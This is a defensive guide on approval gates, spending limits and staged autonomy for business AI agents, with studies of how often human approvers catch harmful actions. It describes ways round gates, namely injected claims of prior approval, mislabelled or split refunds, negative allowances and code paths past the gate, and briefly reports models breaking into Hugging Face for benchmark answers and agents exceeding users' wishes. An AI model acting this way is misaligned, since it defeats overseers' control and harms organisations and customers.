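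The minimum periods come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose framework promotes agents from "intern" through "junior" and "senior" to "principal". Technical and business owners must approve every promotion. The security team must also approve promotion to senior, and a risk committee promotion to principal. The alliance describes a healthcare IT team whose agent spent two weeks only reading data and then four weeks proposing fixes, more than 95% of which people approved without changes. It doesn't name the team or compare these periods with others, so they are a reasonable starting point rather than a tested standard.

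The alliance also requires people to accept more than 95% of a junior agent's recommendations before it is promoted. This is a weak test if the agent has made few recommendations. An agent passes if people accept 39 out of 40, but even if those 40 are a fair sample, the true rejection rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. Acceptance also depends on the approver, and someone who approves everything gives the agent a perfect score. The reminder agent's conditions therefore rely on a reviewer who compares its choices with the records.

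Each stage tests only what the agent does in that stage. A month of excellent drafts does not show whether the agent will send the same email twice, because it has not yet sent any. The limited-action stage therefore needs its own small group of customers.

Demoting an agent should be easier than promoting it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that promotion require evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and that demotion happen automatically when quality falls. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. It also calls for demotion when the team no longer has enough people to check the agent's work, even if the agent has made no mistakes. For the reminder agent, that could happen when two of three clerks are on holiday.

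A large company can apply these rules separately to each type of task. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in Microsoft Azure's network. If they fail too often on one type of fault, the system demotes them for that type only. If failures rise generally, it can return all the agents to only giving advice. Malik, who works at Microsoft, reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, and that fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or show how much the demotion rules contributed to these results.

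Organisations can also limit who uses an agent and which systems it reaches. In October 2025, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released two coding agents to its own employees. The agents were for use on lower-risk systems and could not connect to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and tested a safer way to connect tools. According to IMDA, a second phase began with plans to extend access to developers in other agencies, and later to contractors.

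No agent has to reach the last stage. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating business agents, advises most companies to begin with agents that only retrieve information or that need approval for every action. If drafting already saves most of the time, the organisation may have little reason to let the agent send anything itself, even though titles such as "intern" and "principal" make promotion sound expected.

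### Changes that reopen approval

An approval can become unsafe even if nobody edits the agent. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's procurement scenario, nobody reviews the agent's broad access after launch, and other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions without checking them. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool then needs only carefully worded requests to misuse the agent's access. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

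The first mistake was giving the agent broad access, which reviewers should have refused at launch. A later review could still have caught the mistake, and there was good reason to hold one when other agents came to depend on this agent. If staff added the minor tool after launch, the agent should have gone through approval again then too.

The scenario also calls for a separate system to check whether each action is permitted when the agent attempts it, because people cannot review an agent's permissions every minute. In another of the centre's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can therefore reach account functions that should have required a fresh check, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

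The policy should list the changes that reopen approval. For the reminder agent, they might be:

| Change | Example | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model | Repeat all tests, and return to drafting until the agent passes |
| Tools | The agent gains the ability to send text messages | New security review and tests |
| Data | It can open the sales team's customer notes | New privacy review, and approval from the owner of the notes |
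| Permissions | Its limit rises from 50 to 500 emails a day | New tier check and acceptance of the risk |
| Users | The sales team, or another agent, starts to rely on it | Check who can direct it and what they can see |
| Purpose | It starts to chase private individuals | New request, starting from the first step |

Stanford also lists incidents and near misses that reveal an unknown risk, and changes in the laws that apply, as reasons to review an agent again. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes such as refining a prompt, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Even a light review should include rerunning the tests, since one new sentence in an agent's instructions can change how it handles every case.

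Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments that significantly modify a system covered by the directive must update its impact assessment. They may also have to revise their privacy and security assessments and legal advice.

A supplier may change a model without clear notice, so the agent's owner should run a fixed set of tests every week and after any announced change. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, would automatically demote an agent if its results in repeated tests or live use worsened after a model upgrade. Anyone responsible for an agent should be able to restrict it at once, but expanding its authority should require a new decision, as Cuneo and colleagues recommend.

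### The costs of slow and weak review

Review delays any benefit the agent would bring, and long queues encourage staff to avoid the procedure. Research on ordinary software offers some evidence against heavy review. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reports in *Streamlining change approval* that approval by an outside board or senior manager made delivery worse. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA (2019) recommended review by colleagues during development, with automated checks to catch problems early.

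*The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that managing software changes effectively correlates strongly with more reliable services, but that sending every change to a board does not. These findings are correlations, and they concern changes to software rather than the launch of an agent that can spend money. They are better evidence for using different approval routes for different risks than for any particular route.

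A rough calculation can show how much review an agent needs. Suppose the reminder agent would save £400 of staff time a week, and a four-week review would take £2,000 of specialists' time. Including the four weeks of lost savings, the review costs £3,600. If the main danger is a single £50,000 loss, the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 7.2 percentage points. Suppose another agent, which summarises one employee's notes, would save £50 a week and could cause a loss of at most £500. A two-week review that took £300 of staff time would cost £400 including the delay, so this agent belongs on the light route, because the review would have to lower the chance of the loss by at least 80 percentage points to pay for itself.

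Nobody will know these probabilities accurately, and money is a poor measure of some harms, such as exposing a customer's medical details. But the calculation also shows where an organisation can save money without weakening the review. If the specialists need only four days of the four weeks and the request waits in a queue for the rest, more reviewers or a firm response time would remove most of the delay. Staged release also helps, because the team can start the read-only stage after a short check of data access while the specialists finish examining what the agent will later be allowed to send.

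## Setting the actions that need a person's approval

Even a carefully tested agent will propose some actions that it should not take without approval. The policy has to list these actions so that a system can hold each one until an approver decides. If the list is too short, the agent may do serious damage before anyone looks. If it is too long, approvers receive so many trivial requests that they may stop reading them.

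### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval:

- High stakes, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the organisation liable.
- Irreversibility, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
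- Limits set by the user, such as approval for every purchase over a certain amount.

Users should only be able to make the organisation's limits stricter. If the company's limit is £500, a manager could ask to see every purchase over £100, but should not be able to raise the limit to £5,000.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, written by six cyber agencies, gives IT examples of actions that need a person's approval: resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. It also advises organisations to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person approves it. This is sensible because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

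The Government of Canada's general rule is that departments should include a review step whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, for example by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. Actions are exempt only if their expected impact is demonstrably low and they are trivially reversible.

Applied literally to five actions, the three approaches give different answers:

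| Proposed action | IMDA's triggers | Cyber agencies' examples | Canada's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a draft file | No approval | No approval | Exempt |
| Refund a customer £20 | Approval, because it is a payment | Approval only if the operator considers it high-impact | Approval, because the money is hard to recover |
| Email a report to an outside firm | Approval | Approval, because data leaves the network | Approval |
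| Read 5,000 customer records for a task that needs one | Approval, because it is atypical | No approval while the data stays inside | No approval, because nothing changes |
| Delete an activity log | Approval | Approval, with the request in quarantine | Approval |

Canada's default is the best starting point because it covers actions that nobody thought to list. Its main gap is that it leaves out actions that only read data, which can still expose that data, so an organisation should add IMDA's approval trigger for atypical behaviour.

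Neither IMDA's list of approval triggers nor Canada's default clearly exempts a £20 refund. But IMDA offers its triggers as examples, and one of its levels of human involvement requires approval only for payments above a set amount. A company can therefore reasonably exempt small payments, as long as it limits their total.

Some of these triggers are too broad for software to apply sensibly. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives narrower sample rules, such as requiring approval for emails to anyone outside the organisation who is not on a trusted list. Nobody has yet validated the framework in live use, but a trusted list is more practical than requiring approval for every email.

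An organisation can also let an agent move quickly to a safer state by itself and have a person decide when to leave that state. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's fraud agent that may put a temporary hold on a high-risk transaction, but needs a fraud officer's approval to reject the transaction permanently or block the account. It also describes an agent at a gas terminal that may stop a transfer when validated sensors detect a leak, but only a control room supervisor can approve restarting it. An organisation that bans agents from controlling safety equipment would not allow the second agent, but the pattern is useful elsewhere. Even a temporary hold could stop someone paying their rent, so it needs a time limit.

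### Why the agent must not decide when to ask

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. One reason is that the same mistake can affect both the agent's action and its decision about whether to seek approval. An agent that misreads a suspicious refund request as routine will probably also conclude that nobody needs to check it. An attacker can also trick the agent into skipping approval by writing "the finance director has already approved this" in an email that the agent reads.

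The agent can still ask for help. The cyber agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for organising agents' work in which the model can request a human step but the approver makes the decision. A policy can allow agents to add checkpoints but never to remove them.

The system should also work out the facts that determine which rule applies, such as the type of action and the amount, from the command the agent is trying to run. The agent should not supply them. Suppose refunds over £50 need approval but "goodwill credits" do not. An agent that chooses the label can avoid approval by calling a refund a goodwill credit, deliberately or by mistake.

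### One request from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer asks a shop for a £180 refund because a lamp arrived broken. The shop's agent checks the order and calls the refund tool. Before the call reaches the payment system, a separate program called the gate compares it with the shop's rules.

In the model that Raghav and colleagues propose, the gate can return "allow", "deny" or "approve". "Approve" means that the action must wait for a person's approval. If several rules of equal priority apply, "deny" overrides "approve", and "approve" overrides "allow". If no rule applies, the gate denies the action. The lamp refund needs a person's approval because it is over £50.

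In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, the system then saves the exact tool name and parameters, along with a risk assessment. It sends a request to the designated approver and pauses that task. Meanwhile, the agent can tell the customer that the refund is pending and work on other tasks.

IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and clear, with the risk stated and no long logs. But who writes the request also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that if the agent writes the text, the person approves a description rather than an action. An agent could describe a refund to the customer's card while the saved call contains someone else's. The gate should therefore fill in the important details itself:

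| Part of the request | What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund £180.00 to the card used for order 7731 | The saved call |
| Reason for the checkpoint | Refund over £50 | The gate |
| Recent refunds | None to this customer in the past 30 days | The payment system |
| Evidence | The customer's photograph and the delivery record | Links to the originals |
| Agent's explanation | "The lamp arrived broken" | The agent, with a label saying that nobody has checked it |
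| Deadline | 4 p.m. tomorrow, after which the request lapses | The gate |

Plain-language explanations are still useful for technical actions. In an IMDA case study, Tencent's coding assistant describes a complicated database command as a compressed backup that will not modify the original. A developer should also see the command, in case the explanation is wrong.

The approver can approve the refund, refuse it or edit it. IMDA considers a yes or no enough for straightforward actions, and suggests letting the approver edit more complex ones, such as an agent's plan. An edited request is a new action, so the gate has to check it again. If an approver raises a £900 refund to £1,100, for example, it may need a second approver.

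IMDA suggests requiring approvers to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. An approver could satisfy this rule by writing "Looks fine" without giving the action any thought, so the form could ask which document they checked and what they found in it. Cheng and colleagues would also record the reasons for refusals and other interventions.

When an approver refuses an action, the *Agent-First Tool API* design gives the agent the approver's reasons, which it can pass on to the customer. But an agent that learns that £180 is too much might try four refunds of £45, so after a refusal the gate should send any further refund on the same order to a person, whatever the amount.

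If the approver agrees, the approval must apply only to this refund. *Approve What, Exactly?* warns that an approval naming only a tool or a session can be reused for something else. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, prevents this with a single-use permit that matches the exact operation and its details, so it no longer matches if the agent changes the card or the amount. The permit is also used up if the payment tool reports a failure, which is a good precaution because the money may have left before the connection failed.

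Some products allow much broader approvals. In Tencent's assistant, permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. The assistant can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, for example if a download command the developer approved now includes an instruction to write a file. Lasting approvals save programmers from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, but they would be a poor rule for payments.

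The policy needs to limit how long a request may wait for an answer and how long an approval remains valid. A clerk might refund the lamp by telephone while the agent's request is waiting. To avoid a second refund, the shop could make approvals expire after an hour and have the gate check, just before payment, that nobody has already refunded the order.

An approved action continues and a rejected one ends. If nobody answers, Raghav and colleagues let the organisation choose whether to end the action or keep it on hold. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors can't be reached. Silence should never count as approval. The shop might send an unanswered request to a deputy after four working hours and, if there is still no answer by the deadline, let the request lapse and pass the customer to a member of staff.

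Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a fraud officer doesn't answer an approval request at night, closing it without acting could let a fraudulent payment through. The organisation should decide in advance on a limited action for these cases, such as holding the payment until nine the next morning.

### Gates that the agent cannot bypass

Writing "ask a manager before refunding more than £50" in the agent's instructions is weaker than a gate, just as an instruction is weaker than a limit in the banking system. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot block it, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out. IMDA also prefers safeguards that systems enforce, especially for higher-risk actions.

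A strong gate holds the password to the payment system, and the agent has no copy. The agent can only submit a proposal, and the gate makes the payment if the rules and any approvals allow it. The approval must arrive through a channel that the agent cannot use. If an approver replies "yes" in the agent's chat, anyone who can write in that chat could do the same. A one-time code sent to the approver's phone is little better if the message does not show which action the code approves, because an attacker could use the code for a different one.

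IMDA describes an approval system that Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, built for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow, though a payment within the limit could still be wrong. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so a hostile instruction cannot make it reveal them.

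An approval gate works only if it covers every route to the same result. If the gate covers only the refund tool, an agent may be able to avoid it by issuing store credit or writing code that contacts the payment system directly. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that agents able to run code might bypass an organisation's checks. They also distinguish systems that force every action through the gate from those that rely on the agent to call the gate, which it could skip. Before buying a system, an organisation should find out which kind it is and have a tester try to make a payment without approval.

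Fixed rules are less suitable for risks that are hard to define. A gate can easily check whether £180 exceeds a £50 limit, but it may need another model to judge whether a message sounds threatening. Cheng and colleagues combine the two kinds of check. An organisation that does the same should let the model send extra cases to a person, but not let it waive a fixed rule.

### A refund rule with cumulative limits

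In the first draft of the shop's refund rule, the agent pays refunds of up to £50 automatically, one person approves those above £50 and up to £1,000, and two people approve anything larger.

Because this rule applies to each refund separately, forty refunds of £49 need no approval, although a single refund of the same total, £1,960, would need two people to approve it. An attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it, and a faulty agent may do so by accident. An agent could also avoid the second approver by splitting a £1,200 refund into two of £600.

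The shop can close the gap by applying the bands to each customer's total, including the new refund, and limiting automatic refunds across all customers:

| Customer's refunds over the past 30 days, including this one | What the refund needs |
|---|---|
| Up to £50 | No approval, if automatic refunds to all customers stay within £500 over the past 24 hours and £5,000 over the past 30 days. Otherwise, one approver |
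| More than £50, up to £1,000 | One approver |
| More than £1,000 | Two approvers, who decide separately |

If all forty refunds go to one customer, the agent pays only the first automatically. The second brings the total to £98, so it needs an approver, and the twenty-first brings it to £1,029, so it needs two. If the refunds go to forty different customers within a day, the first ten total £490 and go through. The eleventh would bring the total to £539, so the last thirty have to wait.

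When the agent asks for approval to pay the eleventh refund, it must explain that it stopped because it has already paid ten similar refunds that day. An approver who sees only "£49, damaged mug" will probably agree, and may approve thirty such requests.

The 24-hour period should be rolling. If the limit reset at midnight, the agent could pay £490 just before midnight and another £490 just after. The 30-day limit catches slower losses, since £500 a day would otherwise allow £15,000 in that time. *AESP* (2026), a proposed system for agents' payments, similarly combines a limit per payment with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals.

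*AESP* also deals with a timing problem. Suppose the agent has paid £460 and two £30 refund requests arrive at the same moment. If the gate checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to £490, but together they bring it to £520. The gate should check the total and reserve the money in one step, so that the second check counts the first refund.

If the shop runs several refund agents, they must share the limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a company that tolerates a total exposure of $250,000 and has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to order up to $50,000 of goods. On ordinary days the agents stay well within the total. But one price alert could prompt all of them to buy at once, and six maximum orders would exceed $250,000.

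An agent that passes work to another agent should also transfer part of its own allowance, so that they cannot both spend the same money. *Concordat* does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. The developers fixed the error in the next version. Testers should try negative amounts on any spending limit.

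The shop can check the £50 threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose a five-minute review costs £2 and 2% of refunds are wrong, each losing the full amount. If approvers catch half of the wrong refunds, reviewing a refund of amount A saves 0.02 × 0.5 × A on average, which exceeds the £2 cost only when A is above £200. If they catch every error, the break-even amount is £100. The shop may still prefer £50, because the calculation assumes that errors are equally common at every amount. Attackers will aim for refunds just below whatever threshold the shop sets.

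### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A limit on total refunds is a simple example of a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations arise only from a sequence of actions, as when an agent reads customer data and then emails it outside the company.

Ordinary permissions cannot easily distinguish such a sequence from a harmless one. The gate therefore needs a short record of the task so far, such as the most sensitive data the agent has opened and whether a person has approved anything. With this record, the shop could require approval for every outside email the agent sends after opening confidential data in the same task. It could also require approval for every refund, even one of £10, to a customer whose payment details have been changed in the past week.

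Organisations have to word these rules carefully. One of the paper's examples blocks a high-risk agent's external action if no human approval appears earlier in the task. Read literally, this rule would let the agent send any number of emails in a task once a person had approved one. It should require approval for each email.

Kaptein and colleagues also propose combining several warnings into one score. If each rule estimates the probability that an action would violate it, the probability of at least one violation is:

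v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three rules each give 0.2, v is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so an action can need review even though no single rule rates it as very risky. But the formula assumes that the warnings are independent. If the same unusual address triggers all three rules, the real probability may be much closer to 0.2. The paper reports no experiments and acknowledges that current systems' scores are not calibrated against actual violations. For most organisations, a few fixed rules about known dangerous sequences will be easier to test and explain.

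An agent might also learn to take steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues considered the assumption that current agents do not plan around the gate reasonable but fragile. It became harder to defend four months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get a benchmark's answers. Organisations should therefore keep permissions narrow even when they add sequence rules.

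### Four ways to review an agent's work

A person can review each action, a whole plan, only the exceptions, or a record of what the agent has already done:

| Form of review | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Rare actions with serious consequences, such as a £3,000 refund | Takes the most time, and the approver may miss a pattern across requests |
| A plan | A known batch of work, such as refunds for a faulty product | The agent may need to depart from the plan |
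| Exceptions | Frequent, low-value actions with clear limits | Misses any harmful action that the rules treat as normal |
| Afterwards | Actions that staff can easily reverse | Cannot prevent harm |

Approving a plan works well if the plan is specific. Suppose the shop recalls a kettle that forty customers bought for £49 each. The agent could submit one list of the forty names, order numbers and amounts for approval. The list should have two approvers because it totals £1,960. The gate would then pay only the refunds on the list, once each. If the agent found a forty-first customer, it would need a new approval. A vaguer plan, such as "refund the affected customers", would leave the agent to decide which customers were affected.

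Review by exception depends on the quality of the rules. The lamp refund reaches a person because it is over £50, but a fraudulent £30 claim would be paid automatically. The shop should therefore check a sample of automatic refunds afterwards. Dayos similarly combines later audits of routine IT tickets with an engineer's approval for riskier ones.

Kaptein and colleagues note that a supplier's agent may provide logs but no way to intercept its actions. The organisation can then review those actions only afterwards, so it should limit the agent to actions whose consequences it could accept if it discovered them too late to prevent them.

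The choice also depends on how much time approvers have. The Government of Canada expects departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and how they will resource it. Suppose the shop handles 200 refunds a month, of which 160 are automatic, 36 need one approver and four need two. That makes 44 decisions, which take 3 hours and 40 minutes at five minutes each. If a person also had to approve the 160 small refunds, the total would rise to 17 hours. The shop could instead use one of the hours saved to check twelve of the small refunds properly.

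## Measuring whether human approval catches errors

The break-even calculation for the shop's refunds was based on a guess that approvers catch half of the wrong ones. An organisation that relies on human approval needs to measure the actual share. In recent experiments, people noticed or refused between about 9% and 76% of bad actions, depending on the task and what they could see.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

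Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the programmer to approve these actions. In "auto mode", a separate AI model called a classifier decides instead, labelling proposed actions as safe or dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August and reported an experiment comparing the two methods.

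A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text was different. The classifier judged the same commands:

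| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit can explain only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

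Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to show that auto mode is safe. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted something. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some of the missing data. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

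Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. In a model's grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose manual approval when they work on riskier systems.

The experiment's 75-point gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. But the experiment tested how well people check technical commands in the middle of other work, which is a different task from a finance director considering one large payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

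### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

An approval rate means little unless the organisation knows how many requests deserved refusal. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the rate alone cannot show this. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. An approver at 97% refuses 30 in 1,000, far more than the perfect approver.

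Other evidence does suggest carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to disagree with it, although someone may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

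*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may also keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. This is another reason not to treat a high acceptance rate as grounds for giving the agent more autonomy.

### Experiments on everyday and office tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

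The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven actions that went too far. Another 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them. Those ten included all seven, but this group still approved 46% of the seven.

The remaining 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). There was no reliable evidence that they felt less in control.

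These figures may understate people's judgement. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it, and 88% of those who reviewed every action approved it.

The requests in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, were harder to judge. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests about email, documents or procurement, half of them harmful, on one of four screens:

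| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

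Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Rearranging the evidence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

People do much worse when an attacker has manipulated the agent and nothing prompts them to be suspicious. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants three tasks each. In one task, participants used an agent to help choose the best job candidate, and a CV contained hidden instructions to the agent. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants later reported noticing something odd. An alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. People who notice something odd don't necessarily refuse approval, but the Irish employer's recruiters would have the same difficulty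 spotting manipulation if they relied on the ranking agent's scores.

### Experiments on finished work

Some approvers check a result instead of a proposed action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers use a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes the automatic tests did not detect. The programmers corrected 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

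*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft Research of how people check an agent that uses websites. In the last study, 12 people judged the agent's answers using both the existing display and a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73% with the existing display). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

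*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how well people resisted manipulative web pages when they completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a browser agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured automation bias more directly, by asking 27 radiologists to classify breast images with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of images when the suggestion was correct, but for only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the bias but did not remove it.

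### Whether the results transfer to office decisions

The same weakness appears in coding, email, recruitment and medicine, so an organisation should expect it in its own approvals. The exact rates are much less likely to transfer. Unlike a paid tester, an accounts clerk knows the suppliers and may have to answer for a wrong payment, so the clerk may catch more errors. But half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one bad request a month.

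*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research in this field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The published rates are a good reason for an organisation to test its own approvers, and can serve as rough planning figures until it has.

### A year of approvals

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a year, and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, people would miss about 86 of the 100, and the classifier would miss about 11.

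If each review takes 30 seconds, people would need about 833 hours, roughly half of one employee's working year, or about 61 hours for every harmful action they stop. Thirty seconds is plausible, since the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues ranged from 16 to 39 seconds. At those speeds, the total would be between about 450 and 1,070 hours.

The estimate of 86 may also be too low. Someone who reviews 120 requests an hour reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes. If approvers then caught only 5% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would miss about 95 of the 100.

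The company could also combine people with the classifier:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| People review every request | 86 | 833 |
| The classifier decides alone | 11 | 0 |
| People and the classifier must both approve | 10 | 833 |
| The classifier refers suspicious requests to people | 11 to 52 | 41 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier adds very little protection. Testers refused only six of the 1,053 commands that the classifier had allowed, so the 833 hours of human review would stop about one more harmful action every two years.

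The last row assumes that the classifier also flags 0.4% of harmless requests, as in Anthropic's earlier test. People would see about 490 requests a year, 89 of them harmful, and could spend five minutes on each. If they refused all 89, the only harmful requests to go ahead would be the 11 that the classifier missed. But if they approved 46% of the 89, as Yan's participants did with the actions a model had referred to them, another 41 would go ahead. A flagged request should therefore stay blocked unless the approver records a specific reason to release it.

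These figures combine results from different tasks and versions of the classifier, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict a particular company's results. They also leave out the size of each loss. If one of the 100 harmful requests could cost £1 million and the others £50 each, the company should care mainly about who checks that request.

### Fewer and clearer requests

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would catch more errors if they saw fewer requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested this in a simulation where each request made the next approval more likely. Fewer requests helped only if the remaining requests were the important ones. The level of fatigue was an assumption, but the conclusion is sound because removing a dangerous request from the queue does not make it safe.

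The number of approval requests is a misleading measure of progress because a manager can halve it by raising the threshold for requiring approval, and staff can reduce it by choosing "Always Allow". According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks altogether or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had turned on automatic approval.

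There is better evidence for making approval requests clearer. Besides the exact action, the approver should see the user's original instruction and the earlier steps that affect the action's meaning. For the auditor's file, the request would state that the agent built it from raw invoice rows. But each decision takes about twice as long as with a short description, and people may refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

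To evaluate a new approval screen, the organisation should compare how many planted errors people catch with the old and new screens. Asking approvers whether they like the new screen is a poor way to evaluate it. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, so a display can be popular without helping.

### Trained reviewers

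Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers corrected 57% of the hidden mistakes, compared with 17% for beginners in the programming language. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. But technical experts in the study by Li and colleagues noticed manipulation only 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for other participants, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

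Feedback may help too. The share of hidden mistakes the programmers corrected rose from 28% to 51% after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three tasks, though part of that increase may have come from practice. An organisation could give approvers similar feedback by showing them the requests they wrongly approved last month.

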